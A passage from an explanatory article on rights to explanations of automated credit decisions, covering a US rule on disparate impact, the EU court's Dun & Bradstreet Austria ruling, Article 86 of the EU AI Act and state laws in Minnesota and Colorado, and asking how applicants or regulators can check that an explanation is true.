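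The new rule could still make an accurate notice less useful. Under it, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow claims based on disparate impact, which is the unjustified harm that an apparently neutral policy does to a protected group, such as people of one race. Suppose an applicant learns from an accurate notice that her college's default rate counted against her. She may suspect that this factor penalises Black applicants unfairly, but under the Act she would now have to show that the lender treated people differently because of race. She might still have a claim under another law.

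Opponents have challenged the rule in court. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they didn't ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime, and the two sides will submit written arguments into January 2027.

A separate rule, issued on 1 May 2026, removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders report about small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Business applicants can still get reasons from the lender, but researchers lose data they could have searched for suspicious patterns, such as a lender giving nearly everyone the same reason.

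### A good score and a refused phone contract

The leading European case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, identified only as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

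CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that it had already told CK enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given her a score and told her that the calculation gave equal weight to certain social and demographic data.

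An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, but the company supplied no further information. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city decided that the company had already done enough. She challenged that decision before the Administrative Court in Vienna.

That court noticed that the information CK had received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The judges saw clear signs that the information didn't match the facts, and asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled CK to check it. They reasoned that otherwise any company could provide false information and the right would be worthless.

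The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that people subject to an automated decision have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach it. They need this explanation to exercise another right under the GDPR, to give their view of the decision and contest it. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

The explanation also has to be concise and understandable. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. This would help her, but the company could still pick a convenient counterfactual, as Alice's lender did.

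The Court dealt with the contradiction separately. If Dun & Bradstreet had prepared one assessment for the phone company and given CK a different score, she had a right to see the assessment that the phone company had used. If the results differed, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the one that led to the refusal. An accurate explanation of a calculation that hadn't decided the case, like the one in Maria's letter, wouldn't meet that duty. The Court didn't find that Dun & Bradstreet had given false information. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that the Court interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court.

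The Court held that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The same applies to information about other people. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

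### Newer rights to an explanation

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee sign each decision, but that shouldn't work if the employee has no real influence over the outcome.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is broader in this respect. It covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those used for most credit scoring of individuals and for many purposes in hiring and public benefits. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made the final choice. The article could therefore cover letters like the Swedish ones.

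Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, so anyone who wants to use Article 86 should check whether it already applies to the system involved.

Some US states have gone further than the federal rules on credit. Minnesota's Consumer Data Privacy Act, in force since July 2025, covers significant decisions based on profiling. People can ask why they got the result, see the data used and, where feasible, learn what they could have done to get a different decision. If the data was wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. These rights are close to everything a person needs to contest a decision, but the law exempts much of the data that banks and credit bureaus handle, so it probably wouldn't help Maria.

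In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring organisations that use high-risk AI systems to give the principal reasons for unfavourable decisions and a chance to appeal. Lawmakers later postponed its start to 30 June 2026 amid pressure to rewrite it, so applicants there should check the current version before relying on it.

### A duty to explain without a way to check

A right to a true explanation is hard to enforce if the recipient can't tell whether the explanation is true. The court in Vienna tried to solve this problem by appointing an expert, who concluded that Dun & Bradstreet should give CK at least her own data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. With this information, she could have recalculated her score.

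The company could still have invented a formula that produced the right score for CK. The expert therefore also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. A formula invented for CK alone would probably fail to reproduce other people's scores. Recipients can run a weaker version of this check by comparing their cases with one another.

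The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't adopt the expert's list. The judges in Vienna had asked whether CK must receive enough information to determine whether the decision was based on what the company told her. The Court described what the company has to explain, but didn't give her a right to enough detail to test the explanation. She can check that her personal data is correct under a separate right of access, but she has to rely on the company's account of how the data affected the decision.

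Data protection authorities can look further, because the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need from a company. But somebody usually has to give them a reason to investigate. The Court's procedure for trade secrets starts when a company claims that it has information to protect, and a company that sends a short, plausible and false explanation doesn't need to make that claim.

CK had an unusually clear reason to complain, because she was refused despite a good score. If the company had sent her a poor score with the wrong factors, she would probably have had no reason to suspect anything. Even so, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract.

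US applicants have even less information for contesting a decision. They can check their credit report for errors, but their notice may contain only the names of a few factors, and they can't run the lender's model. In practice they depend on regulators to test notices, and the CFPB has reduced its enforcement.

Lenders can legitimately object to giving every applicant the means to check. Barocas and colleagues note that if people could see many explanations or try out different changes, they might eventually reconstruct the model. Testing by an authority avoids most of this problem because the model stays confidential. If Maria complained, an authority could rerun her application, see that neither reason in her letter had decided it, and require a new letter.
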